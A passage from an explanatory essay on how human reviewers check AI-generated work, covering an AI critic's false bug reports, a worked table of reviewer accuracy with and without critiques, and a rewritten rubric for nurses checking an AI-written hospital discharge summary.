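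CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. Both models are long out of date, and current models can find faults that were far beyond them, but a reviewer still has to decide whether a critique is right.

Suppose that a reviewer alone flags 60% of faulty items and 3% of sound ones, as on form B in the first worked example. An AI critic flags 70% of faulty items and 15% of sound ones, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the reviewer's. In a batch of 1,000 items with 100 faulty ones, the reviewer could use the critiques in two ways:

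| | Missed faults | False objections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 40 | 27 | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Objects whenever the critic does | 12 | 158 | 2.11 | −0.12 |
| Checks each critique first | 15 | 53 | 2.61 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the reviewer checks every critique and rejects 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. A reviewer who accepts every critique catches many more faults, but only by objecting more often, and sensitivity stays about the same. Compared with that reviewer, the one who checks the critiques misses three more faults but avoids 105 false objections.

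What people see on the screen may affect whether they do this checking. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave people different kinds of AI help fact-checking AI-written answers. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only the search results and evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust.

A critique should therefore probably direct the reviewer to the evidence before stating the fault. For example, "Compare the dose in line 6 with page 14 of the record" gives the reviewer something to check, whereas "The dose in line 6 is wrong, 95% confident" encourages the reviewer to simply agree, which takes no more thought on an objection form than approving does on a tick-box form. Critiques could also narrow a reviewer's attention, because someone who has dealt with four critiques of a document may feel that the job is done,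 as they might after finishing a checklist.

### Rewriting a rubric for a medical summary

Suppose an AI has written a one-page summary of a hospital stay for the patient's family doctor, and a nurse checks it against the hospital record. The summary contains three faults. It gives the dose of a blood-pressure drug as 10 mg, although the ward reduced it to 5 mg on the third day. It reports a normal chest X-ray that was never taken. It also leaves out a blood test the patient needs within a week.

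The left column below is a typical tick-box rubric. The right column applies Parnas and Weiss's principle, so reviewers must answer every item with evidence, a location or a named weakness.

| Tick-box item | Rewritten item |
|---|---|
| Are the medicines correct? | Copy the latest dose of each medicine from the record, with its date. Circle any that differ from the summary. |
| Are the allergies listed? | For each allergy in the record, give the line of the summary that mentions it, or write "missing". |
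| Does the record support the test results? | For each result in the summary, give the page of the record that shows it, or write "not found". |
| Is the follow-up plan clear? | Using only the summary, write what the family doctor must do and by when. Then compare this with the ward's plan. |
| Is the summary complete? | Name the most important fact that the summary leaves out. Does the family doctor need it? |

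With the old rubric, the nurse might look up the drug, see 10 mg in the admission notes and tick "correct". The rewritten item requires the latest dose and its date, which leads the nurse to the entry from the third day. The nurse can't give a page for the X-ray and so writes "not found". For the fourth item, the nurse compares the two plans and finds that the blood test is missing.

If the allergies are right, the nurse records the line that lists them, such as "line 4". Finding that line takes about as much work as establishing that an allergy is missing, so the nurse would save little effort by choosing one answer over the other. A supervisor can also check "line 4" in a few seconds. Laitenberger and colleagues list the lack of such a record among the weaknesses of ordinary checklists, because nobody else can repeat the analysis from a tick.

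The fifth item needs care because every one-page summary leaves something out. A nurse who must name a weakness will find one even in an excellent summary, such as not mentioning a broken wrist from 1994. If the hospital counted each named weakness as an objection, it would reject every sound summary. The second question is meant to prevent this by letting the nurse say that the family doctor doesn't need to know about the wrist. Some nurses will still convince themselves that a trivial omission matters, so the hospital should expect more false objections on this item than on the others.

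Other faults fall outside all five items. The summary might carry the wrong patient's name or describe a treatment so confusingly that the family doctor misunderstands it. Laitenberger and colleagues point out that a checklist is usually based on past mistakes, so reviewers who follow one may overlook new kinds. Parnas and Weiss guarded against this by having a few people review the whole design without a narrow assignment. The hospital could do the same with a sample of summaries, and add an item to the form when these reviewers repeatedly find a fault it doesn't cover.

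The main drawback of the rewritten form is that it takes longer. If the tick-box version takes two minutes and the rewritten one takes six, a ward that produces 60 summaries a day needs six hours of reviewing instead of two. Without the extra hours, nurses may start to write plausible page numbers from memory. Software could save some of the time by opening the record at the latest prescription or displaying the relevant page beside each result. But it should leave the answer blank, because nurses could approve a prefilled page number with a click, without checking it.

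A hospital with less time could keep the first three items for every summary and use the other two only for patients with complicated treatment. It could also split the items between two nurses, as in the scenario experiments, although both would then have to become familiar with the same record. For a very short summary of a simple visit, the old rubric may be good enough.

Nobody has tested this rewrite, and the evidence for it comes mostly from software. Before adopting it, the hospital could give one group of nurses the new version and another the old rubric, have both review a mix of sound summaries and summaries with planted faults, and time them. A fair trial would include a third group that keeps the tick boxes but is told which faults matter most, because in the security experiment that instruction accounted for nearly all of the improvement.
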